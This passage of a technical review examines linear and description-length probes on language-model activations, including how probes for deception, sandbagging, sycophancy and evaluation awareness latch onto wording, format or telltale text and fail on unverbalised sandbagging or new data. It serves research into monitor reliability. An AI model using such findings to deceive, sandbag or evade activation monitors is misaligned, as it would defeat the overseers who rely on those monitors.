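| Labels sent | Labels already available for training | Property A: bits per label | Property A: total bits | Property B: bits per label | Property B: total bits |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1–100 | 0 | 1.0 | 100 | 1.0 | 100 |
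| 101–200 | 100 | 0.5 | 50 | 0.9 | 90 |
| 201–400 | 200 | 0.3 | 60 | 0.7 | 140 |
| 401–800 | 400 | 0.2 | 80 | 0.2 | 80 |
| All 800 | | | 290 | | 410 |

On the last block, both probes have the same cross-entropy, and their accuracies could be the same too. The labels for property B still take 120 more bits to encode because the probe needed more examples to learn that property. The uniform code would take 800 bits for either set of labels, so the labels for property A compress by a factor of 800/290 = 2.8 and those for property B by 800/410 = 2.0.

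Voita and Titov also split the online length into two parts. The first is the total cross-entropy, on all the labels, of a probe trained on those same labels. Suppose this is 0.15 bits per label for each property, or 120 bits for all 800 labels. The remainder, 170 bits for property A and 290 for property B, measures the effort of learning the probe.

### How description length separated real labels from random ones

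Voita and Titov tested both codes on Hewitt and Liang's part-of-speech task and its control. They used a network with two hidden layers of 1,000 units, which Hewitt and Liang had found to memorise easily. Layer 0 is ELMo's embedding layer, and lengths are in kilobits.

| Layer | Accuracy, real | Accuracy, control | Variational code, real | Variational code, control | Online code, real | Online code, control |
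|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 93.7% | 96.3% | 163 | 267 | 173 | 302 |
| 1 | 97.5% | 91.9% | 85 | 470 | 96 | 515 |
| 2 | 97.3% | 89.4% | 103 | 612 | 115 | 717 |

At layer 0, the probe was more accurate on the random labels (96.3%) than on the real ones. This isn't surprising, since the word alone determines its random label, while the real label of a word such as "love" depends on the sentence. But the random labels took 267 kilobits to encode, compared with 163 for the real ones. The probe had to store a separate answer for thousands of words to reach that accuracy.

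The difference is much larger at layer 1. Accuracy falls from 97.5% on the real labels to 91.9% on the random ones, while the variational code grows from 85 to 470 kilobits. The uniform code would take about 5,100 kilobits, so the real labels compress by a factor of about 60 and the random ones by about 11.

The sizes of the trained probes support the same conclusion. Both probes for layer 1 started with 1,000 units in each hidden layer. Training removed the unnecessary ones, leaving 55 and 35 units in the probe for the real labels and 272 and 260 in the probe for the random labels. Hewitt and Liang had to search for a suitable size by hand.

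Description length was also more stable than accuracy. With one random seed, the probe was more accurate on layer 1 than on layer 2 (97.48% against 97.31%), but with another it was less accurate (97.38% against 97.48%). The code was shorter for layer 1 with all five seeds. Voita and Titov also tried ten probe sizes and designs on layer 0. In eight of them, accuracy was no higher for the real labels, but the code for the real labels was shorter in all ten.

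Even so, description length doesn't settle which of ELMo's layers represents parts of speech better. The real labels have a shorter code at layer 1, where they are easier to learn, but Hewitt and Liang's linear probe was more selective at layer 2. Subtracting the control also favours layer 2 when comparing codes. The random labels take 385 kilobits more to encode than the real ones at layer 1 and 509 more at layer 2, because words are harder to memorise from layer 2.

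### Trained and random layers

Voita and Titov then compared ELMo with a version that kept its trained embeddings but had random layers above them. On a larger part-of-speech dataset, a probe on layer 1 reached 97.8% accuracy with the trained layers and 95.7% with the random ones, and the online code lengths were 192 and 294 kilobits. For labelling phrases, such as noun phrases, the accuracies were 86.4% and 77.6%, and the code lengths were 570 and 1,081 kilobits. The code length for the embeddings alone on this second task was 1,149 kilobits, so the random layers had added almost nothing.

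Voita and Titov report that the two codes agree, which is true for most of the seven tasks, but the results conflict in a few places. For coreference (deciding whether two expressions refer to the same thing), the variational code at layer 2 was longer for the trained model (56.8 kilobits) than for the random one (54.3). The online code gave the opposite order, with 55 for the trained model and 65 for the random one. The codes also disagree, by small amounts, about whether layer 1 or layer 2 is better for recognising names and for classifying relations. A small difference in description length therefore needs confirmation from a second code or from repeated runs.

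### Recent uses

Researchers still use description length to probe newer models, usually with the online code. *Gender Encoding Patterns in Pretrained Language Model Representations* (2025) uses it to study gender information in language models, because the results of ordinary probes depend heavily on their settings. *Evaluation Framework for Highlight Explanations of Context Utilisation in Language Models* (2025) includes a description-length probe in its study of how models use context.

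*Probing Subphonemes in Morphology Models* (2025) measures how well models of word forms encode features of speech sounds. It reports compression, the uniform code length divided by the online code length, so that results can be compared across languages with datasets of different sizes.

Compression can mislead when one label is rare, as deception usually is in real conversations. If 1% of transcripts are positive, a code based only on that percentage takes 0.081 bits per label, compared with 1 bit under the uniform code. A probe that has learned only the percentage would therefore approach a compression of 12. It is fairer to compare the probe with a code that uses the label frequencies but ignores the activations.

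*Preliminary Insights in Chronos Frequency Data Understanding and Reconstruction* (2026) applies the online code to a model of time series and adds a control with random labels, on the premise that a good probe should compress the real labels but not the random ones. If every example gets its own random label, though, the control, like plain label shuffling, can reveal a leak in the procedure but not memorisation.

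### What can produce a short code

The length of a code depends on choices unrelated to the language model. In *Pareto Probing*, Pimentel and colleagues object that a researcher can choose the prior to favour almost any linear probe. The online code has no explicit prior, but it depends on the type of probe, the training method and the order of the examples. The order matters most when data are scarce, so a researcher with 490 transcripts should average over several random orders. They would also have to begin with a block larger than 0.1% of the data, which is less than one transcript.

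Memorisation can also shorten the online code. If the transcripts come from 40 templates that all appear in the first few blocks, a probe that memorises how often each template leads to deception can encode later labels in fewer bits. Keeping all the transcripts from one template in the same block prevents this.

The hardest problem is that a short code shows only that some regularity in the activations predicts the labels, and this may not be the regularity the researcher had in mind. A superficial regularity is often the easiest to learn. Suppose property A in the worked example is deception, and someone adds the same phrase to every deceptive transcript. A probe could learn the phrase from the first 100 labels and send the rest using about 0.06 bits each, which would shorten the code from 290 bits to about 140. By this measure, the model would seem to encode deception twice as well, even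 though its representation of deception had not changed.

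## Finding out whether the probe reads wording and format

Many real datasets have differences in wording and format between classes, though rarely as obvious as a phrase added to every deceptive transcript. For example, harmful requests may come from one collection and harmless requests from another, with different vocabulary, layout and length. A probe trained on such data can learn a spurious direction, which tracks something correlated with the target property rather than the property itself. Comparison with a random network may not expose this, because training can improve a model's representation of style and layout. Control tasks may also miss it, because a probe can recognise a style without memorising individual words.

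### Knowledge probes that found other features

An early warning came from attempts to find out what a model knows without using labels. *Discovering Latent Knowledge in Language Models Without Supervision* (2022) introduced contrast-consistent search (CCS), which turns each question into two texts, one answered "Yes" and the other "No". It then looks for a probe whose outputs for the two texts, $p^+$ and $p^-$, behave like probabilities of being true. For each question, the loss is

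$$\big[p^+ - (1-p^-)\big]^2 + \min\{p^+, p^-\}^2.$$

The first term is zero when the two probabilities add up to 1. The second is zero when either probability is 0, which stops the probe from answering 0.5 to everything. The hope was that few features other than truth would meet both conditions.

Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2023), in *Challenges with unsupervised LLM knowledge discovery*, proved that any yes-or-no feature of the questions can meet these conditions. Let $h$ be 1 for questions that contain a comma and 0 for the rest, and suppose a probe outputs $p^+ = h$ and $p^- = 1-h$. Both terms of the loss are then zero for every question, so a comma detector has the lowest possible loss. The theorem doesn't show that training would find such a probe, so Farquhar and colleagues also ran experiments.

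One experiment used film reviews and Chinchilla, a language model with 70 billion parameters. Half of the prompts, chosen at random, ended with "Banana" and the other half with "Shed". CCS and two other unsupervised methods classified the reviews as positive or negative with only 50% accuracy. Many of the CCS probes instead separated "Banana" from "Shed" perfectly. In a more realistic version, the prompt stated what a character called Alice thought of the review, and the methods predicted Alice's opinion instead of the review's sentiment. Another prompt, for classifying topics, showed Alice answering correctly except about companies, where she gave wrong answers because she disliked capitalism. Nearly half of the CCS probes then gave Alice's wrong answers about companies.

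Logistic regression with labels worked well in all the experiments. "Banana" was equally common in positive and negative reviews, so the word didn't help the probe predict the labels. But labels don't stop a probe from using a distracting feature that occurs in only one class.

Farquhar and colleagues also admit that their probes may not have tracked Alice's opinion. Each prompt ended by calling the review positive or negative, and the probes may have detected whether this word matched the one in Alice's opinion. So evidence that a probe does not detect the target property does not always show what it detects instead.

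### How a correlate gets into the probe direction

Suppose activations have two coordinates. The first is 1 for deceptive texts and −1 for honest ones. The second is 3 for dialogue and −3 for prose. In the training data, every deceptive text is a dialogue and every honest text is prose, so the class averages are (1, 3) and (−1, −3), and their difference is (2, 6). A probe that uses this difference as its direction gives format three times as much weight as deception.

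| Text | Activation | Score | Classified as |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deceptive dialogue | (1, 3) | 20 | Deceptive |
| Honest prose | (−1, −3) | −20 | Honest |
| Deceptive prose | (1, −3) | −16 | Honest |
| Honest dialogue | (−1, 3) | 16 | Deceptive |

Held-out texts from the same source are all of the first two kinds, so the probe's accuracy and AUROC are both 1. More data from that source would not change either score. If a test set contained only the last two kinds, both scores would be 0. With equal numbers of all four kinds, accuracy would be 0.50 and AUROC 0.75.

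If the property moves the activations by $a$ in either direction and the correlate moves them by $b$, the difference of means is proportional to $(a, b)$. A positive example with the layout of the negative examples then gets a score proportional to $a^2 - b^2$, so the probe misclassifies it whenever $b$ is larger than $a$.

Logistic regression can give weight to the layout even though the first coordinate is enough for perfect accuracy. *Probing Classifiers are Unreliable for Concept Removal and Detection* (Kumar, Tan and Sharma, 2022) analyzes maximum-margin classifiers, which place the boundary as far as possible from the nearest training examples. It proves that, under some simplifying assumptions, such a classifier gives weight to a correlate even when the true feature separates the classes perfectly. The correlate only has to separate the examples that would be nearest the boundary if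 the classifier used the true feature alone. Logistic regression without a weight penalty approaches the same solution if the classes are separable and training continues long enough. In the example, using only the first coordinate leaves a margin of 1, while the direction (1, 3) leaves a margin of √10, or about 3.2.

Counterexamples in the training data can help, depending on the method and the examples chosen. Adding one deceptive prose text at (1, −3) and one honest dialogue at (−1, 3) reduces the maximum-margin classifier's weight on layout to zero. If the two are clearer cases of deception and honesty, at (2, −3) and (−2, 3), layout gets a sixth of the weight that deception gets. The difference of means hardly changes in either case, because one counterexample among 100 deceptive texts lowers their average layout coordinate only from 3 to 2.94.

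### Comparing the probe with a text-only classifier

Researchers can check for a spurious direction by training a simple classifier on the text, without the language model. If word counts predict the labels as well as the probe does, the probe's score isn't evidence that it detects anything beyond wording.

Wang, Wei and colleagues (2025), in *False Sense of Security*, tested whether probes for harmful requests rely on wording and format. They combined collections of harmful requests with collections of ordinary instructions or questions, and trained linear probes on the last-token activations of models with 4 to 72 billion parameters. For every combination, the probes were more than 98% accurate on new examples from the same two collections. They then trained naive Bayes classifiers, which add up the evidence from individual words or short sequences of words. These were between 84% and 100%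 accurate, with most above 95%.

The result shows that the data were too easy to test whether the probe detected harm or only vocabulary. A more informative comparison uses texts whose labels can't be guessed from individual words. XSTest, a benchmark that tests whether models are overcautious, pairs harmful requests such as "How can I kill a person?" with safe ones that contain the same alarming words, such as "How can I kill a Python process?"

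Tsatsos (2026), in *Linear Probes Transfer from Base to Distilled Language Models despite Rotation*, trained probes on XSTest for four families of models. Each test used a type of safe prompt and its harmful counterpart, both left out of training. Tsatsos also tried several text-only classifiers, the best of which used sequences of three to five characters. A second test set, from outside XSTest, had 1,319 requests from OR-Bench that sound harmful but are safe, 655 toxic ones, and 500 everyday instructions.

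Choo, Song and colleagues (2026), in *Structured but Silent*, probed for what a query requires, such as whether the model has to look something up. They wrote 220 queries with misleading wording. One says that a report titled "Current Stock" lists 44 cables, then asks how many cables the report lists. The title suggests that the model needs live inventory data, but the answer is in the query. Their baselines included word counts and a separate neural network that converts sentences into vectors. *Dissociating the Internal Representations of Sycophancy in LLMs* (2026) compared probes for sycophancy with a classifier based on word counts.

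| Property and test data | Probe's lead over text-only classifiers |
|---|---|
| Harmful requests, XSTest | 0.15 to 0.20 AUROC |
| Harmful requests, OR-Bench and everyday instructions | 0.03 to 0.20 AUROC |
| Sycophancy, Gemma-3-12B | 0.01 to 0.03 AUROC |
| Sycophancy, Llama-3.1-8B | 0.03 to 0.08 AUROC |
| Requirements of a query, misleading wording | 20 to 24 percentage points of accuracy |

For Gemma, the word-count classifier alone had an AUROC of 0.97 on sycophancy about facts and 0.91 on sycophancy about opinions, so wording alone may explain most of the probe's accuracy. The probes of Choo and colleagues clearly did more than count words. Tsatsos's probes fall between these cases because they beat the text classifiers but also flagged 29% to 42% of the safe OR-Bench requests that sound harmful. Tsatsos concludes that the probes partly detect the appearance of harm.

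A probe can also outperform a text classifier because the classifier is weak. In *Deep Minds and Shallow Probes* (2026), a word-count classifier for toxic text had an AUROC of 0.836 when trained on 500 labels and 0.904 when trained on about 5,082. Comparing a probe with the 500-label version would have exaggerated the probe's advantage.

If "strangle" never appears in the training data, a word-count classifier also can't use it, whereas a language model's activations may place it close to "kill". A probe could therefore beat word counts by responding to a wider range of alarming words, and still not distinguish harmful text from text that only sounds harmful. This could explain part of the gap that McKenzie and colleagues found for high-stakes conversations. They trained a word-count classifier on synthetic conversations, and it did significantly worse than one of their probes on evaluation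 datasets from other sources.

A language model that reads the text is a much stronger baseline. In tests on AI agents, Hollinsworth and colleagues' probes outscored several such monitors. A fixed model's activations contain no information beyond what is in the text, so when a probe scores higher, the text classifier has failed to extract something. The stronger the classifier, the less likely it is that what it missed was just vocabulary.

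### Changing the meaning and keeping the form

Rewriting the test examples gives more direct evidence of what a probe responds to. Wang and colleagues asked GPT-4o to replace harmful content in requests with harmless content while keeping the grammar and length, so "How to make a bomb" became "How to make a bread". A probe that detects harm should stop flagging the rewritten request, so one that still flags it is probably responding to sentence patterns.

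The probes still flagged most of the rewritten requests as harmful. Across all combinations of models and datasets, they correctly classified only 8% to 37% as harmless, 63 to 91 percentage points below their accuracy on the original data. Wang and colleagues then had GPT-4o paraphrase the harmless versions to remove phrasing typical of the harmful datasets. Accuracy largely recovered, as the table shows for probes trained with Alpaca, a collection of everyday instructions.

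| Model | Harmful dataset | Original data | Harmless rewrites | Paraphrased rewrites |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-3-4B | AdvBench | 99.0% | 24.4% | 82.7% |
| Gemma-3-4B | HarmBench | 98.6% | 24.5% | 90.5% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | AdvBench | 99.5% | 20.6% | 96.0% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | HarmBench | 99.3% | 21.0% | 98.0% |
| Qwen2.5-14B | AdvBench | 99.5% | 26.4% | 99.8% |
| Qwen2.5-14B | HarmBench | 99.5% | 36.5% | 100.0% |

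Wang and colleagues conclude that the probes mainly learned instruction patterns and trigger words. As evidence for the role of trigger words, they report that the probes flagged 40% to 80% of XSTest's safe prompts. Logistic regression and a small neural network did no better than the original probes on the harmless rewrites.

The experiment is good evidence that form affects these probes' scores, but it doesn't show that harmfulness has no effect. The rewrites are all harmless, so accuracy on them is the share that scores below the probe's threshold. Suppose every rewrite scores slightly lower than the request it came from, but both still score above the threshold. Accuracy on the rewrites would be zero, even though the score had responded to the change in meaning every time. To check for this, a researcher can count the pairs in which the original scores higher than its rewrite.

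The rewriting may also have changed more than the meaning. GPT-4o was instructed to use similar-sounding substitutes, such as "book" for "bomb", which can produce strange requests. The probes may have reacted to that strangeness, and paraphrasing could have removed it along with the instructional patterns.

Their test on new datasets has the same limitation. HarmBench and AdvBench contain only harmful requests, and Dolly, another collection of instructions, contains only harmless ones. One probe on Gemma-3-4B scored 99.6% on new examples from its training sources, 29.5% on HarmBench and 84.6% on Dolly. Its detection rate on HarmBench was therefore 0.295 and its false-alarm rate on Dolly 0.154. These two rates give one point on an ROC curve, and since the curve can't go down, they limit the AUROC to

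$$0.295 \times (1 - 0.154) \approx 0.25 \;\le\; \text{AUROC} \;\le\; 1 - 0.154 \times (1 - 0.295) \approx 0.89.$$

At the upper end of this range, most of the loss would come from a threshold that no longer suits the data. At the lower end, the probe would rank harmless requests above harmful ones. In the worst case, a probe on Gemma-3-27B flagged 10.2% of Dolly's requests but none of HarmBench's. A threshold problem can't fully explain this result, because the probe's highest scores across the two datasets all went to harmless instructions.

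Wang and colleagues also asked three of the models directly whether requests were harmful, and the models answered correctly 96.5% to 100% of the time. They infer that the models understand harm and that the probes fail to use that understanding. But the requests in this test were unmodified, so the models' answers could also have depended partly on typical phrasing.

### Crossing format with context

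Probes for evaluation awareness usually learn from benchmark questions and ordinary chat messages, which differ in layout as well as purpose. Devbunova (2026), in *Is Evaluation Awareness Just Format Sensitivity?*, built a dataset with all four combinations of format and context:

- benchmark questions in their usual format, from MMLU, ARC and GSM8K;
- casual messages that users had sent to chatbots, from a collection called ShareGPT;
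- ShareGPT messages that the language model DeepSeek-V3 had rewritten as multiple-choice questions or structured word problems;
- casual opening lines from MuTual, a benchmark of dialogues.

The first and last sets count as evaluation, and the other two as deployment. Devbunova trained one probe on Llama-3.1-8B in the usual way, using only the first two sets, after matching the texts for length. Devbunova also trained a probe on all four sets and called this paired training. The table shows how often each probe classified a text as evaluation.

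| Training | Benchmark questions | MuTual lines | ShareGPT messages | Rewritten ShareGPT messages |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Usual | 98.8% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 94.5% |
| Paired | 98.5% | 100.0% | 0.0% | 7.2% |

The usual probe classified text by its format in all four columns. It wrongly labeled 94.5% of the rewritten user messages as evaluation and missed every casual line from a benchmark. When DeepSeek rewrote user messages in an academic tone without changing their format, the probe flagged almost none, so formality was not the cause.

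The rewrites also needed checking, because DeepSeek had sometimes filled in answers to the questions it was writing. The probe flagged only 55% to 70% of the multiple-choice rewrites until Devbunova removed those answers. Leaving them in would have made the probe's reliance on format look smaller.

Paired training reduced the error on rewritten messages from 94.5% to 7.2%, so the activations differed between the classes in some way that did not depend on format. The usual probe therefore failed because of its training data, and its failure is not evidence that the model lacks evaluation awareness.

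It is less clear that the paired probe detects evaluation awareness. All the deployment texts, and none of the evaluation texts, come from ShareGPT. A probe that detects the topics people raise with chatbots could do well on all four sets, because the rewrites keep those topics. The test examples came from the same sources as the training examples, so accuracy on them couldn't show whether this happened. Devbunova also acknowledges that MuTual's opening lines are only a stand-in for conversational evaluation.

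The paired probe also classified all 920 prompts from AdvBench and HarmBench as deployment, although both are test sets. The model may not recognise these prompts as tests, or the probe may have learned only to recognise its four training sources. Leaving a whole source, such as GSM8K or MuTual, out of training would be a better check.

*Evaluation Awareness Is Not One Capability* (Nayan, Sampath Kumar et al., 2026) used Devbunova's dataset to test how well 32 open models could themselves tell evaluation from deployment. The best AUROC was 0.622. An instruction-tuned version of Gemma-2-9B scored 0.508, compared with 0.676 on ordinary chat transcripts. The models' own answers, like the usual probe, depended heavily on format.

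Nayan and colleagues found probes more robust in a different test. They trained a logistic-regression probe on questions about whether a model was in development or in use, then tested it on reworded versions of held-out questions. Rewording cut the accuracy of Gemma-2-9B's own answers from 57.5% to 33.8%, but the probe's AUROC stayed at 0.98 or above. They conclude that rewording disrupts the model's answers but not its internal representation. The test makes it unlikely that the probe relied on exact wording. But rewording normally keeps the subject of a question, so a probe that relied on the subject would also pass.

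### Predicting the source and removing it

When each class comes from a different dataset, a probe might recognise the dataset rather than the class. In *Linear Probes Detect Task Format, Not Reasoning Mode*, Sahoo, Jain and colleagues (2026) examined this using 250 deductive problems from LogiQA, 250 inductive ones from ARC-Challenge and 250 abductive ones from αNLI. (Abductive reasoning means finding the best explanation for some observations.) A linear probe at layer 32 of the 40-layer model Qwen3-14B identified the kind of reasoning with 100% accuracy.

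A probe trained to predict which dataset each example came from also reached 100% accuracy. It had to, because each class came from its own dataset, so the two probes had the same labels under different names. A more informative test is whether a probe can separate two datasets of the same class, such as two collections of harmless instructions. If it can, dataset identity is easy to decode, and the main probe may be using it.

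Sahoo and colleagues then tried to remove format from the activations. They used regression to predict each activation from the dataset's name, the number of answer options and the length of the response, and subtracted the prediction. A new probe trained on what remained was right about 33.5% of the time, compared with 33.3% for guessing. They conclude that format entirely explains the original separation.

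This conclusion is too strong, because the procedure would give the same result if the model did represent the three kinds of reasoning. Ignoring the small effect of the weight penalty in their regression, a prediction from the dataset's name alone is the average activation for that dataset, so subtraction leaves

$$r_i = h_i - \bar{h}_{\text{dataset}(i)}.$$

The average of $r_i$ is now zero in every dataset, and so in every class. The difference of means is therefore zero, and no logistic regression weights fit the full data better than all zeros. Adding the other two features to the regression doesn't change this. If all French texts came from one dataset and all English texts from another, the same subtraction would reduce a probe for language to chance accuracy.

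Sahoo and colleagues acknowledge that the subtraction may remove real signal. They leave to future work a milder version that would remove only the number of options and the response length. When they compared LogiQA with ARC alone, where every problem has four options, accuracy was still nearly perfect. The number of options therefore can't be the only cue, but the probe could still be using vocabulary or subject matter.

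They also ran two tests that did not use the probe. In the first, they compared the model's written solutions with descriptions of the three kinds of reasoning, and the closest description was the intended one only 42.5% of the time. This suggests that the model reasons in much the same way on all three datasets, although the short descriptions may miss real differences. In the second, they added the difference between two class averages to the model's activations. This had no clearly larger effect on performance than adding random directions did (p = 0.286), but the test used at most 15 problems.

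Removing differences due to an example's source is more informative when every dataset contains both classes. Subtracting each dataset's average activation then removes differences between datasets but keeps differences within them. Suppose one dataset has mostly honest replies and another has mostly deceptive ones. After the subtraction, a probe that only detects which dataset a reply came from will fall to chance, while one that detects deception should keep much of its score. The subtraction can still leave in a cue that occurs within every dataset, for example if deceptive replies are always longer.

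### Deleting the telltale text

A deception monitor can look good because the transcript contains explicit evidence of deception, such as instructions to deceive in the system prompt or an open statement of it in the chain of thought. Developers normally remove such text before testing monitors that read outputs. *Linear probes rely on textual evidence* applies the same precaution to probes for sycophancy, bias and sandbagging (deliberately doing badly on a task). Removing the telltale tokens lowered AUROC by 8 to 38 points, depending on the setting.

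The study also included models trained to show a behaviour without putting it into words. On these models, the AUROC was 0.58 for bias, compared with 0.74 in the unfiltered test, and 0.51 for sandbagging, compared with 0.89. Chance level is 0.5, so a sandbagging probe that scores 0.51 is useless for detecting sandbagging that a model doesn't put into words.

These two comparisons change the model as well as the text, so wording may not explain the whole drop. A model trained to give wrong answers may have lost the ability to give right ones, or picked up a habit of answering badly. Its activations might then contain no sign of deliberate underperformance. The drops from filtering don't have this problem if the model stays the same.

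Deletion can also remove too little or too much. Dropping only the activations at the telltale tokens may leave their content at later positions, such as the replies in Bajwa and Poesio's transcripts, because attention may already have copied it there. Deleting the words before the model processes the text prevents this, but may also remove what prompts the model to behave deceptively. A chain of thought may be part of how the model arrives at the behaviour, so a lower score after its removal can mean that the probe relied on an announcement, or that the model no longer did the relevant reasoning.

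### Training a probe on its own false alarms

In *Probing the Probes*, Lysnæs-Larsen, Eggen and Strümke (2025) measured how well a probe can do without ever seeing the target property. They used ResNet-50 and 148 kinds of object, such as horses, cars and buildings.

1. Train a standard probe on 50 images with a horse and 50 without.
2. Run it on more images without horses until it has wrongly flagged 50 of them.
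3. Train a second probe to separate these false alarms from ordinary images without horses, with the false alarms labelled "horse".
4. Test both probes on new images with and without real horses.

Across the 148 kinds of object, the standard probes averaged 81% accuracy and the deliberately misaligned ones 74%, compared with 50% for guessing. The directions of the two probes had an average cosine similarity of 0.62, higher than the 0.44 between the directions for sinks and toilets, which often appear in the same rooms. Visualisations suggested that the standard car probe responded to roads and vegetation, and that the building probe often relied on the upper corners of the image, where the sky tends to be.

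An accuracy of 81% is therefore weak evidence that a probe has found the object. But the experiment doesn't show that 74 of those 81 points come from the surroundings. The second probe learns from images that the first one mistook for horses, and some of these may contain a cow or another animal that resembles a horse. Some of the similarity between the two directions may come from these shared features.

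Lysnæs-Larsen and colleagues tested the role of the surroundings more directly by replacing the backgrounds of the test images with random ones. They included a probe trained with outlines of the objects to respond only where the object is.

| Probe | Accuracy, normal images | Accuracy, random backgrounds |
|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression | 0.829 | 0.551 |
| Difference of means | 0.804 | 0.535 |
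| Trained with object outlines | 0.633 | 0.590 |

The probe with the lowest accuracy on normal images had the highest accuracy on random backgrounds. Someone choosing a probe by its accuracy on normal images would therefore have rejected the one that depended least on the background. Part of the drop in accuracy for the other two probes may have occurred because the edited images look unnatural. Changing the background also can't show whether a horse probe responds to any large animal.

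The false-alarm procedure needs no outlines or edited images, so researchers could also use it on text. They would collect honest transcripts that a deception probe wrongly flags, train a second probe to separate those from other honest transcripts, and test the second probe on real deception. If it did nearly as well as the first, the test set would need more honest transcripts that resemble deceptive ones.

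## Testing truth and deception probes on data from other sources

Held-out examples usually come from the same source as the training examples, so they have the same prompts, layouts and kinds of deception. A probe used as a monitor will run on text that differs in all of these. Researchers can estimate how well it will work on such text by training it on one dataset and testing it on datasets that other people built with different methods.

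### Building a transfer table

A transfer table has a row for each training dataset and a column for each test dataset. To fill it in, a researcher:

1. splits every dataset into a training part and a test part, keeping variations on one scenario together;
2. fixes the layer, the weight penalty and the way of combining tokens before looking at any transfer results;
3. trains one probe on each training part;
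4. scores every test part with every probe, without retraining any of them or reversing their signs;
5. reports the AUROC in each cell, with the number of examples and a confidence interval.

The diagonal contains the usual held-out scores, and the other cells measure transfer. If a cell's score is close to the diagonal scores, the probe still ranks positives above negatives on the new data. If the score is near 0.5, the ranking is no better than chance, and if it is well below 0.5, the probe mostly ranks negatives above positives.

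In *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis*, Ying, Ravfogel and colleagues (2026) trained probes on Llama-3.3-70B using true and false statements of five types: definitional, empirical, logical, fictional ("Peter Pan can fly") and ethical. A probe trained on any one type worked well on the others. For example, a probe trained on definitional statements had an AUROC of 0.99 on empirical ones. The same probes scored only about 0.55 on sycophantic lies, in which the model abandoned its own answer to a science question because a user who claimed expertise preferred another.

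In one dataset, the prompt told the model to pretend to be dishonest. The user would then expect false statements, so the dataset labels the true ones as lies. Probes trained on it scored about 0.28 on ordinary statements because their predictions tended to be reversed. A researcher can't detect this reversal without labelled examples from the new data. Probes trained on ordinary statements scored about 0.55 on this dataset, so the result of transfer in one direction doesn't reliably predict the result in the other.

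High scores across several datasets are less informative when the datasets are similar. *Rift* (2026) reports an AUROC of 1.000 for all six transfers between three subjects, including geography and science, in Qwen2.5-1.5B. All three subjects used the same template for lies, and the paper acknowledges that the probe may have learned the template. The results show that the probe transfers between these subjects, but the experiment doesn't test it on another form of deception.

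### How pooling changes AUROC

Some papers merge several new test sets and report a single AUROC. The merged score also compares positives from one dataset with negatives from another, which no cell of the transfer table does. If dataset $d$ has $P_d$ positives and dataset $e$ has $N_e$ negatives, and $A_{de}$ is the probability that a positive from $d$ scores above a negative from $e$, then

$$\text{pooled AUROC} = \sum_{d,e} \frac{P_d N_e}{P N}\, A_{de},$$

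where $P$ and $N$ are the total numbers of positives and negatives. Only the terms with $d = e$ measure performance within a dataset.

A probe could score every text in dataset A higher than every text in dataset B, perhaps because A consists of dialogues. The table shows two cases.

| Deceptive and honest texts in A | Deceptive and honest texts in B | AUROC within each dataset | Pooled AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
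| 50 and 50 | 50 and 50 | 1.00 | 0.75 |
| 80 and 20 | 20 and 80 | 0.50 | 0.80 |

Both cases have 10,000 pairs of one deceptive and one honest text. With balanced datasets, the probe misranks the 2,500 pairs that combine a deceptive text from B with an honest text from A, so it scores 0.75 even though it ranks the texts within each dataset perfectly. With unbalanced datasets, it correctly ranks all 6,400 pairs that combine a deceptive text from A with an honest text from B, misranks the other 400 cross-dataset pairs, and gets half credit for the 3,200 pairs within datasets. A probe that can't detect deception in either dataset therefore scores 0.80.

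Pooling can also hide a difference in difficulty between datasets. Bajwa and Poesio tested five deception probes on two new datasets, and the pooled AUROCs were between 0.571 and 0.722. At a false-alarm rate of 1%, the probes detected only 1.8% to 7.5% of the deceptive examples. When the datasets were scored separately, the AUROCs were 0.818 to 0.992 on AI Liar and 0.554 to 0.706 on Roleplaying. The pooled score is close to the score for Roleplaying alone because Roleplaying supplies 742 of the 796 examples. AUROC is calculated from pairs of one deceptive and one honest example, and 87% of these pairs are within Roleplaying, while fewer than 1% are within AI Liar.

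Bajwa and Poesio suggest that AI Liar is easier than Roleplaying because only the system prompt changes, as in their training data, whereas in Roleplaying the replies differ.

Even a single dataset can mix easier and harder cases. Goyal, Cen and Ho (2026), in *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?*, tested probes on conversations in which a user states a harmful purpose and the model may falsely deny knowing the answer. On the whole dataset, the AUROC was 0.870 for Qwen-2.5 72B and 0.559 for Llama-3.3 70B. When they kept only replies that denied knowledge, so that the probe had to tell false denials from true ones, the scores were 0.624 and 0.623. The full dataset made the probe look much better on Qwen than on Llama, but it performed nearly the same on both models in this harder test.

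### Early tests of truth probes

In 2023, Azaria and Mitchell trained classifiers on a model's activations to predict whether a statement was true. Levinstein and Herrmann then tested such probes on negated statements. According to *One Probe Won't Catch Them All*, the probes misclassified even negations of statements from their own training data. A probe that had learned only to associate "Paris" with "France" would make this mistake, because both words also appear in "Paris is not in France".

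Marks and Tegmark's *The Geometry of Truth* (2023) reached a more favourable conclusion, that sufficiently large models represent the truth of simple statements linearly. Their datasets covered topics such as the locations of cities, Spanish translations and comparisons of numbers. Negated statements helped them distinguish truth from likelihood. True negated statements about cities were generally less likely as text than false ones (the correlation between truth and Llama-2-70B's log probability was −0.63), but truth probes often worked on these statements anyway. Marks later reported that transfer improved with size across Llama-2 models with 7, 13 and 70 billion parameters.

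In 2024, *How well do truth probes generalise?* made a broader comparison. It combined eight ways of finding a probe direction with 18 training datasets and 10 layers of Llama-2-13b-chat, which gave about 1,500 probes. It tested each probe on all 18 datasets, which ranged from film reviews to school science questions, and measured recovered accuracy. This is a probe's accuracy on a dataset divided by the accuracy of the best probe trained on that dataset. Among probes on middle and late layers, 36% had a recovered accuracy above 80%. The best probe, a difference of means trained on sorting encyclopedia entries by topic, averaged 92.8%.

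These results are fairly good evidence of transfer, but the measure is lenient. If the best probe on a yes-or-no dataset is right only 62.5% of the time, guessing already recovers 80% of its accuracy. The author found the reference accuracies sensible but did not include them in the post. The 92.8% also comes from the probe that scored best, out of about 1,500, on separate questions from the same 18 datasets, so it probably overstates how well that probe would do on a new dataset.

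### Deception probes on new kinds of deception

Transfer has been less reliable for deception. *One Probe Won't Catch Them All* tested Gemma-2-9B probes on ten deception datasets. Probes trained on part of the dataset they were tested on reached an AUROC of at least 0.993 on nine of the ten. A probe trained on a standard pair of prompts, "honest person" and "deceptive person", averaged 0.689. Its scores ranged from 0.374 on a part of MASK about well-known facts to 0.984 on a game in which the model must convince someone of a lie.

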